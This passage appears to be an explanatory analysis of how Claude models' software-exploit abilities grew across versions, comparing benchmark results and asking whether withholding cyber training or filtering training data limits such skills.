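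Anthropic attributes the increase to general improvements. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult software-engineering tasks, and many of the same abilities should also help with exploits. After the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that the institute increasingly sees cyber skill across the field as a by-product of progress in programming and working independently.

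A moderate improvement in general ability could produce a very steep rise in exploits, because an exploit involves many steps that all have to work. If a model completes each step with probability p, and a task has k independent steps, then

chance of completing the task = pᵏ

The following numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Chance of completing each step | Two-step task | Ten-step task |
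|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70% | 49% | 3% |
| Middle model | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| Stronger model | 97% | 94% | 74% |

The middle model is less than a third better than the weaker one at each step, but it completes the ten-step task about 12 times as often. The formula is only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent and a model can retry a step that fails. But the ExploitBench results show a similar pattern. In the version of the test that urges a model to continue when it stops early, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the 16 abilities and Opus 5 averaged 10.14. The average didn't quite double, while the number of complete exploits, counted over both versions, rose about fiftyfold.

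General ability may not explain the whole increase. Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws before Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, so the model may have read about some of them. Anthropic may also have made other training changes that happened to help. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can't rely on leaving out cyber tasks to keep exploit skill at the previous model's level.

### Nearly level at discovery, behind at exploitation

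Opus 5 found some kind of flaw on almost as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5 did, but built complete exploits for far fewer. The pattern was similar in the Firefox test, where Opus 4.8 reached a full exploit in 13% of the attempts that made at least some progress, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

This is close to the split a developer would want. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the difference as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive cyber training. If that is right, leaving out that training limits exploit development but barely affects bug discovery.

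However, the same pattern could appear without any difference in cyber training. Finding a flaw usually takes fewer steps than exploiting one, so a model with slightly less general ability might almost match a stronger one at discovery but still trail it at exploitation. In the invented example, the middle model is 13 percentage points behind the stronger one on the two-step task and 39 points behind on the ten-step task.

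The OSS-Fuzz discovery score may also have reached a ceiling. Mythos Preview, released before Mythos 5, had some success on 76.7% of targets. Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Mythos 5, had some success on 78.7%, according to Anthropic, although it built more complete exploits than Mythos 5. Four models of differing strength scored between 76.7% and 80%. The other fifth of the targets may contain no flaw that any of these models could find. If so, the test can't distinguish good bug-finders from excellent ones, and Opus 5 might be further behind Mythos 5 at discovery than the scores suggest. The test also counts a single crash as some success, however minor the flaw behind it.

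Of the three tests, only OSS-Fuzz supports the claim that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also cites the Firefox results, but in that test the model receives the crashes at the start. A partial score there means that it gained some control over the values the processor is working with, which is an early stage of exploit development.

The size of the gap in exploit development is also uncertain, because the counts are small (four complete exploits against 13). If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

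The Firefox gap is much larger, but it may depend on very few flaws. The test allows five attempts at each of 50 crash categories, and the model can look through the available crashes and choose the most promising. Mythos Preview built full exploits in about 70% of attempts. According to *Firefox 147*, the rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic excluded the two most easily exploited flaws, and the model used only four different flaws in all. Opus 5's 131 exploits and Mythos 5's 221 could also come from a handful of flaws, and one or two that Opus 5 had trouble exploiting could account for much of the difference between the models.

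Some results do suggest that leaving cyber tasks out of training made Opus 5 worse at developing exploits. On CursorBench, a programming test, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. It beat Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench and on a computer-use test. If exploit development depended only on general ability, we might expect Opus 5 to be about as close there. Instead, its shortfall is mostly in exploit development, which is what withholding cyber practice should produce.

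Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 when it announced Opus 5, but didn't say whether Mythos 5 had practised cyber tasks. If it hadn't, leaving that practice out of Opus 5's training can't explain the gap between them. Even if Mythos 5 did practise cyber tasks, the two models differ in other ways. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, and Anthropic doesn't consider it more capable overall. A proper test would compare two versions of one model, trained identically except that only one practised cyber tasks.

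### Mostly one weakness family

Anthropic doesn't break these results down by weakness class, and the tests cover a narrow range of classes. In OSS-Fuzz, a model earns the lowest passing grade for a memory-safety crash. The Firefox and ExploitBench tasks both involve attacking a browser's JavaScript engine, mainly by corrupting its memory. These scores don't measure a model's skill at SQL injection, for example.

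Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 is therefore mostly in exploiting memory-safety flaws. Its injection skills may have improved too, since general programming ability should help with both kinds of exploit. That gain may be smaller, because an SQL injection often takes fewer steps than a browser exploit and Opus 4.8 may already have been good at it.

ExploitGym, a larger public benchmark, covers 869 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on it with a two-hour limit per attempt. The benchmark groups its tasks by the kind of software under attack, so even scores broken down by group wouldn't separate one class of weakness from another.

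### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Exploiting these weaknesses takes a wider mix of skills than the browser tests require. The model starts with access to the network and has to move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal, such as copying out data.

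The institute found that Opus 5 performed about as well overall as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a range that imitates a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. On a harder version with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. But it was less consistent than the two Mythos models in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average. It made limited progress on a simulation of industrial equipment that only Mythos Preview has completed.

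The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside. So withholding cyber practice doesn't seem to have made Opus 5 much less dangerous than Mythos 5 in that setting. An intruder on a poorly maintained network can often use a known weakness or a stolen password, so skill at building new browser exploits may matter little there. However, the ranges are easier than many real networks because they are small and nobody responds when the model sets off an alarm.

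Opus 5 did worse on CyScenarioBench, a test built by the security company Irregular that simulates long, multi-stage attacks. On the nine scenarios Anthropic ran, Opus 4.8 solved 24.4% on average, Opus 5 33.7% and Mythos 5 47.0%, so Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap between the other two models. These scenarios include active monitoring and simulated employees, which may explain why the result differs from the institute's. Because there were only nine scenarios, two or three could also account for most of the difference.

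The two sets of results make it harder to say what Opus 5 lacks. It fell behind on CyScenarioBench, where the main difficulty is planning and recovering from mistakes, which suggests that its weakness isn't limited to exploit development. But it did not fall short on the institute's ranges, as it should have if it were behind in cyber work generally.

### The gap closed within two months

Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 only in exploit development. It built complete exploits for 17 OSS-Fuzz targets, and did so in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts and 222 of 410 ExploitBench attempts. Its OSS-Fuzz discovery score stayed about the same.

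Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and reports that the model equalled or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. The Opus line was well behind at exploit development in July but had caught up by late September.

Anthropic's summary of these results doesn't say whether the company again left cyber tasks out of training. If it left them out, general progress was enough to close the gap, and the omission delayed the capability only briefly. If it had started training on them, the rapid catch-up would be evidence that such training matters. Anthropic rates the new model level with Fable 5.1 on most work (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, similar cyber scores are roughly what we would expect from general ability alone.

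### Filtering what a model reads

Unlike the Claude comparisons, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering in a controlled experiment, though on biology rather than cyber tasks. The researchers trained several models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, but removed material related to biological weapons from some models' training data. Any large difference between the models should therefore come from the missing material.

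For the strict filter, the researchers used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, then removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This eliminated 8.42% of the documents used in the main stage of training and 9.36% of those used in a shorter final stage, which had more specialised and instructional text.

Such a filter also removes harmless documents, since an ordinary article about vaccines might mention two of the terms. For a second model, the researchers kept the strict filter in the main stage but added a classifier in the final stage to check whether each flagged document was actually a concern. This version removed 4.96% of the final stage's documents and replaced them with flagged documents that had passed the classifier, so that the model still trained on a similar amount of science. Filtering with both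 steps used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The researchers chose that amount of text so that the unfiltered model would score 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The filtered models scored much lower, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what had been left out, training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Retraining can often restore knowledge those methods hide, but a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time.

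A filtered model can still relearn what was left out. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, so someone with more data and computing power could retrain the model much further. When Rosati and colleagues retrained a filtered model, it relearned hazardous biology, though more slowly than the altered models in their comparison.

Filtering also comes closest to meeting Yoon and colleagues' strict standard, because the model trains without the forget set from the start. The main uncertainty is whether the filter caught everything, so O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much.

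### Why exploits may be harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their method could work in other domains, but software exploits would be a difficult case. They tested for side effects by checking whether the models kept abilities unrelated to hazardous biology. For software, a developer also wants to keep related abilities, such as checking buffer lengths and repairing SQL queries. Documents about preventing a flaw use much the same terms as documents about exploiting it, so a strict filter would remove both. A classifier would have to judge the purpose of text that often serves both.

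Filtered models can also still use information that someone gives them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could work with the missing biology when the request included it, and a web search could supply the same information. Adding a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text partly made up for this, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

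This weakness probably matters more for exploits than for biology. A biology question often depends on a fact the model has to know already, but much of the information needed to develop an exploit is in the program itself, which the model can read, run and experiment with. ExploitBench also gives the model the fix. A model that had never read about out-of-bounds writes might still work out from the code that a program writes past the end of a buffer. It would probably find the later steps of an exploit much harder if it hadn't read about the established techniques.

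Opus 5 became much better at exploits than Opus 4.8 without practising them, which suggests that general programming ability contributes a good deal to exploit skill. But both models had probably read about exploitation, so we can't tell from their results how far general ability would go without that reading. Filtering text about exploitation out of the training data and also withholding practice might limit exploit development more than either does alone.

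Filtering could also test transfer more cleanly than any of the unlearning experiments. A researcher could train one model on data without documents about one weakness class, train an otherwise identical model on the full data, and compare the two on other classes. Any gap between them could not come from a mechanism that suppresses several classes at once, because filtering removes the material before training instead of suppressing what a model has learned. Models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* are probably too weak to build realistic exploits, so the study would have to start with simpler skills, such as recognising a flaw or avoiding it when writing code.
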